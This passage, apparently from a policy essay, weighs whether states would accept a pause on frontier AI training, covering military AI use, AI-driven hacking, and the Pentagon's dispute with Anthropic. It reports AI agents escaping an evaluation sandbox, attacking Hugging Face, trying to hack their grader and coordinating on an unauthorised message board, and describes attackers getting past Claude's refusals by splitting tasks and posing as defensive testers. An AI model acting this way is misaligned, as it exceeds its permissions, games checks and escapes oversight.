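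China's military buys commercial language models. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes requests to deploy models trained by some of China's leading AI companies. Reuters, in a story carried by BusinessWorld, reported signs of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, in a dozen tenders, although it could not verify every tender it saw. Private firms are also important suppliers. In another dataset of Chinese military AI contracts, CSET found that nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than any other category of vendor. Two-thirds of these nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010.

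These purchases suggest that China's military finds models some months behind the best American ones good enough to build on. The tenders show what officers wanted, but they are little evidence of whether it worked.

### How fast the Pentagon can absorb new models

American policy assumes that the newest model matters a great deal. In the AI Acceleration Strategy of the Department of War (2026), the January memorandum that ordered an "AI-first" force, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) He ordered his AI office to arrange with suppliers to give the forces the latest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. He also told the department to accept that "the risks of not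 moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

The strategy is good evidence that the Pentagon wants new models and would resist losing them, but weak evidence that they bring a large military advantage, because Hegseth gave no measurements. He launched seven "pace-setting projects", including Swarm Forge and GenAI.mil, and required initial demonstrations within six months. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the July deadline passed without the demonstrations, and the department had said nothing about the projects' status by mid-August.

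Kane and Chaudhry argue that military competition depends more on how broadly a force integrates a technology than on who fields the most advanced version first. They worry that hurried testing will be self-defeating, because operators learn to distrust a model and work around it if nobody has mapped the ways it fails. In May the department went from one supplier of frontier models on its most secret networks to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate their models.

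The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found similar gaps. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the Pentagon's office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts as of February, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan were unfinished in April. Stanley's figures in May imply that about one in forty GenAI.mil users had received any training. He told Congress that the world's best computer-vision models "mean nothing inside a broken workflow". Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary, made the same point to Pruet and colleagues by describing a feast set before someone whose jaw is wired shut.

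A more capable model may, however, be easier to integrate, since it needs less exact instructions and can write the code that connects one old system to another. If so, an army that stopped getting better models would also integrate AI more slowly. This applies to some extent to office work and software, but less to secret networks, where security approval takes time however capable the model is. Michael said he could not just "turn on a few other models that easily" to replace Claude on those networks.

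### What a two-year pause would cost

During a two-year worldwide pause, armed forces would keep Maven, GenAI.mil and their Chinese counterparts. If the pause covered only general-purpose models, they could also keep improving the specialised models in drones and interceptors. They would still have plenty of work to do with existing frontier models, and much of the benefit of those models is probably still to come. Project Maven began almost nine years before the Iran war, but when the war started there was still no way to get an analyst's note from 2019 into the targeting database.

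A pause would deprive armed forces mainly of better analysis and planning. Anthropic reported in June that the length of task models can reliably finish was doubling every four months. If that rate held, a two-year halt would forgo six doublings, or a 64-fold increase. Nobody knows how much of that increase would turn into military advantage. Pruet and colleagues suggest one way the advantage could come in jumps. Some military moves look attractive at first and turn out badly only several decisions later, so a side whose AI looks further ahead than its opponent's can set traps that the opponent cannot see.

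A pause could also erase the American lead over China, which Michael puts at six to twelve months. If the pause capped every developer at the level of the best existing model, Chinese developers could catch up within the first year. If it froze each developer at its current level, the lead would survive, but China would have less reason to sign. Either way, competition would shift toward adopting existing models. The CSET researchers think China has structural advantages there, because subsidies and tax breaks encourage its companies to adapt civilian products for the military, while American procurement has long been slow. A Pentagon official could therefore object to a pause even if American forces kept all their present capability.

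The biggest potential loss from a pause is faster scientific research. Pruet and colleagues imagine a scenario in which AI has made research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040 that would amount to a century of progress at the old rate, and the United States would be sending out the last of its new missile submarines into seas where rivals might be able to find them. In February they found few measurements of how much AI speeds up research, though they judged that the case for a speedup was getting stronger. A defence ministry that takes the scenario seriously has more at stake in future models than in anything Maven did in Iran. It might still prefer a worldwide pause, because three NATO countries and Russia rely on hidden submarines for their nuclear deterrent, and a pause would help keep those submarines hidden.

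## Why offensive cyber capability is hard to give up

Armed forces could do much of their AI work with the models they already have. But offensive cyber capability, the ability to enter, spy on or damage another party's computer systems, depends heavily on how good the newest general-purpose models are, and those models improved abruptly in 2026. Hacking is therefore the best evidence for premise 1. It also gives states particular reasons to fear a pause, because they hack one another constantly and in secret.

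Many intrusions rely on a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets an outsider do something the owner did not intend. An attacker has to find the flaw and then write a program, called an exploit, that takes advantage of it. The software's developer can fix the flaw with a patch, but only after learning of it, and users stay exposed until they install the patch. Finding flaws and writing exploits used to require experts, and there were few of them.

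### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it would not release to the public because of its skill at hacking. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly simple test. The researchers put a program and its source code on a system cut off from the internet and asked the model to find a security flaw. The model then read the code, ran the program and checked its guesses on its own. Many copies worked at once on different files, and a final copy filtered out trivial reports.

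The model found flaws in every major operating system and web browser and wrote working exploits for them. The oldest flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

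Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment.

The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the institute's simulated attack on a company network, which takes 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Shah's (2026) *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a month later a newer version finished the same simulation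 in six of ten attempts, and a second one that no earlier model had finished in three of ten.

Nobody was defending these simulated networks, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether the model would get into a well-defended system. A rival's military networks are presumably among the better defended, so the results are better evidence of the danger to ordinary companies than of what an army would gain.

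Anthropic gave the model first to organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its count of more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first weeks drew some suspicion. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, thought there was "something fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic would not release details. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, does include a check on part of the work. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, examined 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model had rated serious. They confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as serious.

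Epoch AI, a research group, counted the serious flaws publicly reported by 21 notable organisations and found that the June total was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the Mythos announcement. Some of that rise may be because more people were looking for flaws.

### Hacking skill comes with coding skill

Anthropic's model gained its new hacking abilities without the company setting out to teach them. Carlini and colleagues attribute them to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, and add that the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws. Fixing a program and attacking it both require understanding how it can fail.

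States therefore can't easily agree to keep improving AI at everything except hacking. A developer can train a model to refuse hacking requests and can filter what users ask, but the model still has the ability. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) switched off the safeguards on Anthropic's public models in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* and found that several could write exploits too. A government that holds a model's weights, or has a suitable contract with the developer, could also have the safeguards switched off.

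To stop rivals' hacking from improving, states would have to stop improving models that write code, which are among the industry's most valuable products. A government willing to give up a weapon might still refuse to give up the commercial product that comes with it. But this is also a reason to prefer a general pause to a narrower cyber treaty, because a halt to all frontier training would not require separating legitimate coding ability from hacking ability.

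### One search serves attack and defence

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks into foreign networks and helps protect American military ones. In April, two sources told Axios that the agency was using the AI model Mythos Preview (*Scoop*, 2026). They did not know how the agency was using it, but most other organisations with access were searching their own systems for flaws. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* later relayed a Financial Times report that the agency was using the model for offensive operations. One person close to the arrangement said it would help the agency get into networks in countries such as China and Iran. It was unclear whether the agency had used it in a live operation, and the agency would neither confirm nor deny the report.

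The NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos both to test the American military's own defences and to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), an August New York Times article that ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer. It did so on an "experimental" basis while the Pentagon was banning Anthropic's products elsewhere. Senior NSA officials argued that finding and patching flaws in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without Mythos. A recently departed official said that shutting it off would have been "unilateral disarmament".

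Nearly all of this comes from unnamed sources. It is good evidence that the agency wanted the model badly enough to get an exception to the ban, but it does not show how much the agency has gained from the model.

Cyber defense and offense also start with the same work. An agency that finds a flaw in common software can report it so that everyone gets a patch, or keep it for breaking into other people's systems. Because the agency can decide after the search is over, a foreign government watching the search cannot tell which it will do, and would be prudent to assume it will keep the flaw. That government then has a reason to start its own search, even if the agency meant only to protect itself.

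The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that because cyberattacks are already common, "no sane leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools" in the hope that someone else would punish an attacker. It adds that Chinese hackers have used an open-weight model against Taiwanese government websites.

During a pause, leading states would keep the tools they already have, and a state that caught another cheating could resume its own training instead of relying on others to punish the cheat. Open-weight models are a more awkward problem. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* puts the best of them less than a year behind the frontier. If a pause let open-weight developers catch up to the best existing model, criminals might within a year have a model about as capable as the defenders' own, and the defenders would have nothing newer.

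### Secret use short of war

Intelligence services use their hacking tools all the time, whereas a state can own nuclear weapons for decades without firing one. During the Biden administration, Chinese hackers broke into American communications networks, water systems and power grids in the campaigns known as Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. Neither led to war. Jen Easterly, who ran the American cybersecurity agency at the time, told the New York Times that such intrusions worried officials before AI made headlines, and that the problem is now urgent because AI could amplify them.

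The best-documented case of a state using AI in this way became public in November 2025. Anthropic said with "high confidence" in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's Claude Code tool to try to get into about thirty organisations worldwide. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

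The group's operators chose the targets and built a system that used Claude to carry out most of the attack. They got past Claude's training by splitting the attack into harmless-looking tasks and telling it that it worked for a security firm running defensive tests. Claude then surveyed the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign.

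The attackers succeeded in only a small number of cases. Claude sometimes made up login details, or presented public information as a secret it had extracted. The attribution to China also comes from Anthropic itself. Still, a commercial subscription gave the group the labour of a hacking team, and the response was mild. Anthropic closed the accounts, told the victims and worked with the authorities.

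A government that stopped improving its hacking would feel the loss straight away, because better hacking brings in intelligence every week. It would lose little by pausing work on a weapon meant only for a major war, so long as peace held. Secrecy also makes it easier to continue hacking, since neither the public nor the victim may ever find out. The campaign is weaker evidence about the need to train models, however, because the group could misuse an American frontier model instead of building its own.

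### How a stock of flaws runs down

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state's model finds 1,000 flaws in software that a rival uses. The software's developers learn of all the flaws, perhaps by running a similar model, and every 60 days they patch half of those still open. After *t* days, 1,000 × (1/2)^(*t*/60) flaws remain, which is 125 after 180 days. To keep 1,000 unpatched flaws available, the state would have to find 500 new ones every 60 days.

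In the other case, the state tells no one and nobody else finds the flaws, so all 1,000 stay open until day 180. The rival then gets a comparable model, uses it to find 600 of the same flaws, and patches them immediately.

| Day | Flaws left if developers know of them | Flaws left if the state keeps them secret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 60 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 120 | 250 | 1,000 |
| 180 | 125 | 400 |

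Publicly known software flaws are useful to an attacker only until they are patched. How many secret flaws a state keeps, and for how long, depends on when a rival's AI model catches up and how many of the same flaws it finds. If a state held 1,000 secret flaws and the rival's model found 950 of them, only 50 would remain secret. Neither state can work out the overlap without seeing the other's list. Keeping flaws secret also leaves a state's own citizens exposed if they run the same software.

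A state that stopped developing AI alone would lose ground to its rivals. A worldwide pause could favor the state in the lead. If the pause began before a rival had a comparable model, the software flaws that the leader had found and kept secret would stay useful for much longer. The leader might like that, but the rival would have a reason to refuse the pause.

Actual patching is slow, at least for open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. According to its public tally, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects by 2 November and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, or 12%. In the invented example, developers reach 12% in about 11 days. The true share is probably higher, since some projects fix flaws without announcing it and recent reports have had little time to produce a patch. But in May some maintainers were already asking Anthropic to send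 its reports more slowly.

Companies that maintain their own code patch flaws faster. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 in three weeks.

A patch can also help attackers for a while, because it shows them where the flaw was. Xiao and colleagues gave Mythos Preview recent patches and asked it to write exploits for computers that hadn't installed them. It produced eight exploits from 18 Firefox patches in roughly 12 hours, and another eight from 21 patches for the core of Windows, at about $2,000 each. Even organisations that manage updates well can take a week or more to install a Windows patch everywhere. In 2017 the WannaCry attack came 59 days after the relevant patch, and defenders can no longer count on that much time.

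Slow patching weakens the case that a state must always have the newest model. An old flaw that nobody has fixed is as useful to an attacker as a new one, and existing models have found far more flaws than people have dealt with. In November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the nearly 38,000 possible flaws on Anthropic's list.

### What a rival can find

Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but they cannot detect a list of software flaws stored in a file. Nor can a government safely judge a rival's ability from the models the rival has made public. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. A month later it announced a model that could do both. Anyone who relied on the March statement would have badly underestimated what the company had in its laboratory. Anthropic announced its result, but an intelligence service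 would have strong reasons to keep the same result secret.

The attack on Hugging Face in July shows how hard it can be to judge the scale of an operation even afterwards. It began inside OpenAI, where AI agents were trying to get past a common hacking evaluation. According to OpenAI's timeline, on 8 July they regained internet access they were not supposed to have. They then attacked Hugging Face, which Amodei describes as unrelated to their task, and tried to hack the software grading them.

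In late August, METR, an AI research institute, found that roughly 700 OpenAI agents had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Early accounts had put the number at one or two. About 1,200 agents had traded more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. The attack caused minimal economic damage.

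No government was behind the attack, so it is not evidence of what states do with AI. But outsiders did not learn how many agents there were until late August, even though the company they belonged to was willing to publish a report and accept an independent review. A government assessing a rival's secret programme would have much less information. Its own newest model is also one of its better guides to what the rival might be capable of, and it would lose that guide if it stopped its own work.

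### Whether existing models are enough

During a pause, a state might still get better at hacking with its existing models. The AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview performed better the more computing power testers let it use per attempt, up to the highest limit they tried. Together with the backlog of unpatched flaws, this finding is a serious objection to the idea that states need new models.

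Newer models find flaws that older ones miss. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 the AI Security Institute thought AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the newest models then beat even the faster trend, though this may have been a one-off. At the slower rate, a two-year pause would give up three doublings, or an eightfold gain. At the faster rate, it would give up about five, or roughly a 34-fold gain. No one knows how many more successful break-ins a 34-fold gain would bring. Existing models would probably meet most of a state's present needs, but the state would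 still fear a rival that had secretly carried on training.

### Whether hacking decides conflicts

Cyberattacks have rarely decided a conflict. The 2025 campaign got into only a few of its thirty targets, and Volt Typhoon did not bring down the American power grid. This matters little for premise 1, because states want good intelligence whether or not it wins wars. It matters more for premise 4, because a state could accept imperfect verification of a pause if a rival's secret lead in hacking would not be decisive.

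The argument that cyber capabilities make a pause impossible depends on hacking being so dangerous and so fast that a state would have no time to respond. Some officials do talk that way, including CIA director John Ratcliffe, who has said that AI's capabilities are "akin to digital nuclear weapons". Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Mythos proved "beyond doubt" that AI models are strategically important tools. Goldstein, in his essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, worries that a future self-improving model could break into military command systems.

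In August the Trump administration told the leading companies that it would review new models for the ability to break into classified systems or the networks that control nuclear weapons. A lead in that kind of hacking could be decisive, and a rival might learn of it too late. The published tests don't establish that models have this ability, because they included no defenders, but a government planning for the worst would not find that very reassuring.

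### Whether defenders gain over time

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run. They compare AI with fuzzers, programs that feed software huge amounts of random input to see what makes it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard way of making software safer. A developer who fixes a flaw before releasing a program removes it for every user, so attackers have to keep finding new ones.

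The writer Drew Breunig, cited in Willison (2026), argues that if a model keeps finding flaws for as long as someone pays for the computing, security depends on the defender outspending the attacker. Large companies might manage that, but volunteer projects probably can't without help. Xiao and colleagues write that owners of industrial controls and medical devices often can't install available patches quickly.

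If time does favour defenders, a pause should help them, because they could work through the backlog of flaws with today's models while no better model appeared to find new ones. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the programme, instead calls the new capabilities another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI, so that friendly defenders get each new model before attackers do. This makes sense if somebody is going to build the next model anyway. If nobody did, defenders would not need the lead to gain time, but they would still need to trust that nobody was building one in secret. The defenders' advantage therefore makes a verified pause more attractive but no easier to verify.

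### Whether shared fear could support limits

American and Chinese companies, banks and ministries use much of the same software, and both governments worry about attacks on it. In May, during Trump's visit to Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep such models from "nonstate actors" (ThreatBeat, 2026). Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, told the New York Times that Chinese officials seem more interested in arms control for AI than for nuclear weapons.

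Two governments that distrust each other could realistically agree to keep hacking models away from criminals, because neither would have to give up anything of its own. Such an agreement would do little to bring about a pause, since both could honour it in full while training better hacking models for their own agencies.

The Hugging Face attack points to a danger that would give governments more reason for restraint. In September, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of more capable agents might be able to take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such a swarm could come from a government's own laboratory, and a lead over its rival would not protect it. A government that took this seriously would have a reason to slow its own training even if it could not see what its rival was doing. It would still have to weigh that danger against the intelligence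 it would lose and the possibility that its rival would not slow down.

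## Whether a government could continue if its companies stopped

Fear of a rival's hackers gives a government a reason to keep developing AI, but not the ability to do so. Premise 2 holds that a government can obtain newer models even if its companies stop. No government has had to try this. The closest case came in 2026, when the Pentagon fell out with the only company that supplied frontier models to its most secret networks.

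### What frontier development needs and who has it

Training a frontier model takes compute, money, researchers and data, and starting from the weights of a good existing model saves a lot of time. Companies hold most of these resources in both countries.

| Input | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Cloud and AI companies own most of the data centres; a Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips | Technology companies own most of the data centres but struggle to get the best chips |
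| Money | Mostly investors and customers | Technology companies, with some help from state funds |
| Researchers | Mostly company staff | Company staff, plus universities and state-backed laboratories |
| Data | Companies; agencies also hold secret records | Companies; agencies also hold secret records |
| Weights | Companies, with some copies on government networks | Companies, which publish many of them |

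Chips are the hardest of these to replace. Goldstein, in his essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, attributes the American lead in AI mainly to better access to compute. American experts think China may be six months or less behind in models but several years behind in making advanced chips, according to New York Times reporting relayed by Hindustan Times. A Chinese state programme would probably run short of chips before it ran short of people. Taking over Chinese companies would not help much, because they are short of the same chips.

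Money is easier for a rich state to find. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, the largest sum any company has raised that way, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian news story. WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026) puts the Pentagon's 2026 budget request at $961.6 billion, including $33.7 billion for science, technology and autonomous systems. The share sale raised about 2.4 times that $33.7 billion, but only about 8% of the whole request. The comparison is rough, since Anthropic can spread its spending over several years and will not spend all of it on training, but it suggests that the US government could pay for a frontier programme if Congress agreed. China also spends heavily, and in 2024 it set up a third national chip fund worth 344 billion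 yuan (about $47 billion).

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had its own versions, Claude Gov. That July the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, about 0.25% of what the company later raised from its share sale. The terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of what followed.

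In talks in autumn 2025 about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its original 25 pages of terms but kept the two conditions on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that Claude could not yet handle lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon replied that both categories include many unclear cases and that it could not argue them one by one with a private company, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026). The Pentagon held that the military has its own standards for using the tools it buys.

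On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats seem inconsistent, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable. Amodei refused on the 26th.

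The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He wrote "We don't need it, we don't want it", but also threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful during those six months. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. The war against Iran began a day later, and American forces used Claude in it.

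Officials kept negotiating anyway. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Emil Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. In April senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, which the National Security Agency was already using despite the ban. The government clearly wanted Anthropic's newest models more than its public statements implied.

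### How long it took to switch

In mid-March Pentagon official Cameron Stanley said that it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran off Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). On 1 May the Pentagon approved eight companies for its classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists them as Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX, Reflection and Oracle. In its announcement, the Pentagon presented the approvals as a way to avoid depending on any one supplier, according to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026).

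Of the eight suppliers, only OpenAI, Google and SpaceX were competing with Anthropic to build the most capable models, so not all eight could replace Claude. Nvidia mainly sells chips, while Amazon and Oracle mainly rent out computing power.

In September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic and that Maven had moved "months ago". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude. He had an obvious interest in saying so. But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that Claude was embedded in Maven, and that the department was still using Claude for intelligence work and operations against Iran about a week before the Pentagon announced, on 5 October, that it had stopped (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops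 using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*).

The switch took a little over seven months and ran past Hegseth's deadline of late August. In mid-July the Air Force told major contractors to strip Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September, but about a month later it told them they did not have to do so immediately. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at CSET, told the BBC that the delay showed such models are "not just plug and play". Even so, a large military changed its main AI supplier during a war, and there is no public evidence that operations suffered badly.

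Switching suppliers may have changed the terms less than the dispute suggests. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But in a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". If the written limits are similar, much of the argument was about who gets to interpret them. However, in November Michael described Anthropic's terms as ruling out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those limits are much broader than the two conditions in the court's account.

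### What the courts decided

The Pentagon had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She also found that the company was not covered by a law aimed at adversaries who might sabotage military systems.

The appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one, under a law with a broader definition. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority found it enough that Claude's training might make it unreliable in an operation, even without hostile intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer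 researchers at one agency. Judge Lin had noted that those researchers, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, were using the commercial version rather than Claude Gov, and that Anthropic fixed the problem.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

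Both cases concern the government's power to exclude a supplier. Neither court had to decide whether the government can force a supplier to keep working, which matters more for premise 2. But the California case established what a government keeps if a supplier stops working with it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic cannot see, alter or shut down a copy of Claude once it is on the Pentagon's systems. That copy also cannot be updated like ordinary software, because a newer version means a newly trained model. The Pentagon could therefore have kept running its existing copies, at least technically, but it had no way to produce newer versions.

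### One company refusing and every company stopping

In 2018 Google's staff had forced a similar break. The company was supplying image recognition for Project Maven, and several thousand employees signed a letter saying Google should not be in the business of war. About a dozen resigned. That June Google said it would not renew the contract, which ended in 2019, and other contractors, including Palantir, continued the project. Google later returned to military work. *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*, a Reuters story carried by Hiru News, cites a report that Google's 2026 deal lets the Pentagon use the company's AI for "any lawful government purpose".

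Project Maven continued after Google left, and the Pentagon also replaced Anthropic in a dispute over two uses of Claude that the company had refused. Both cases are fair evidence that one company's objections don't stop a determined military. They don't show whether a government could continue if all its companies stopped, because the replacement companies were still improving their models and Anthropic itself never stopped training.

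Michael explained why he wanted several suppliers by asking Vincent's group of reporters what would have happened if the Pentagon's only model "hadn't kept up with the frontier". Having several suppliers protects the Pentagon if one falls behind. If they all paused, the Pentagon could still switch between them, but none would have anything newer to sell.

### Ordering companies to stop and ordering them to work

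The US government has shown that it can stop a company quickly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models the company had launched days earlier. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not easily sort users by nationality, so it shut off both models for every customer that night.

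Officials cited national security and used export control law, which normally governs the transfer of sensitive technology abroad. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this application of the law unprecedented, because it restricted merely using a model, and says it raises legal questions. Anthropic complied without waiting for a court to rule. A government could probably enforce a pause at home, at least for a while, but it would need better legal authority for a permanent rule.

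Making a company build something is harder. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them ahead of other customers'. But the Commerce Department's rules under the Act let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a customer unwilling to meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its two conditions were regular terms. A company that had stopped training new models for all customers could argue that it no longer supplied them. Either argument could fail, because courts might defer to the president in an emergency, as the appeals court did over the designation.

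However courts ruled on a company's contracts, the Defense Production Act's power to set priorities excludes employment contracts, so the president could not use it to stop researchers from resigning. The Act is much better suited to securing computing power. Cloud companies already rent it out, and an order to serve the government first is close to what Congress had in mind in 1950.

The most drastic option is for the government to take over the companies. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. Congress could grant that authority for AI companies, but the government would have to pay their owners. It would have the model weights, the data centres and the code, but would still need the staff to stay.

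China's government has fewer legal obstacles. Its 2017 intelligence law requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and no independent court is likely to stop the Communist Party from directing a company. The big Chinese developers seem very unlikely to stop against the Party's wishes, so premise 2 may hardly apply there. If they did stop, it would probably be because Beijing had agreed to it.

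### Building without the companies

A state could also start from an open-weight model and train it further. It would avoid the cost of the original training and begin less than a year behind the frontier. But to surpass the best existing model, it would need to do the expensive research and training that the companies had stopped doing.

Another problem for Washington is that the best open-weight models are Chinese. In the California case, government lawyers argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version of Claude by training it to misbehave in ways that tests would miss. They also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. An agency that worries about Anthropic on those grounds should worry much more about a model from a Chinese developer. A Chinese programme could use the same Chinese models without that worry.

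America's national laboratories are the obvious place for a government programme because they have staff with security clearances, secure buildings and long experience with very large computers. But they built those computers mainly for scientific simulations, including of nuclear weapons. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, has about 44,000 accelerator chips, whereas Musk's first Colossus data centre already had around 200,000 in 2025. The laboratories also depend on the companies. After Trump's order in February, the agency that runs the nuclear weapons laboratories told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models.

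China has more experience with state-backed training. In 2021, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research institute, announced a very large language model, Wu Dao 2.0. Commercial developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have since overtaken it, which suggests that a state-backed laboratory can build large models but may find it hard to stay ahead.

### Whether a state programme could keep pace

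The usual objection to premise 2 is that governments lack the talent and capital. Given the budget figures, the objection about capital is weak for the United States and China, though Congress would take time to approve a new programme. Talent is a more serious problem, because a large share of the researchers at American AI companies were born abroad and a secret programme would probably exclude those who are not citizens. Anthropic needed 18 months of vetting before the Pentagon cleared its facilities for top secret work, and a new government programme would have to vet its own staff.

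Some researchers would also refuse to work on a government programme. Google's staff refused over image recognition in 2018. The docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that in March 2026 employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief, in a personal capacity, supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. Both companies were then doing business with the Pentagon or about to. If the companies had stopped because they thought further development was dangerous, many of their staff would presumably think a government programme was dangerous too.

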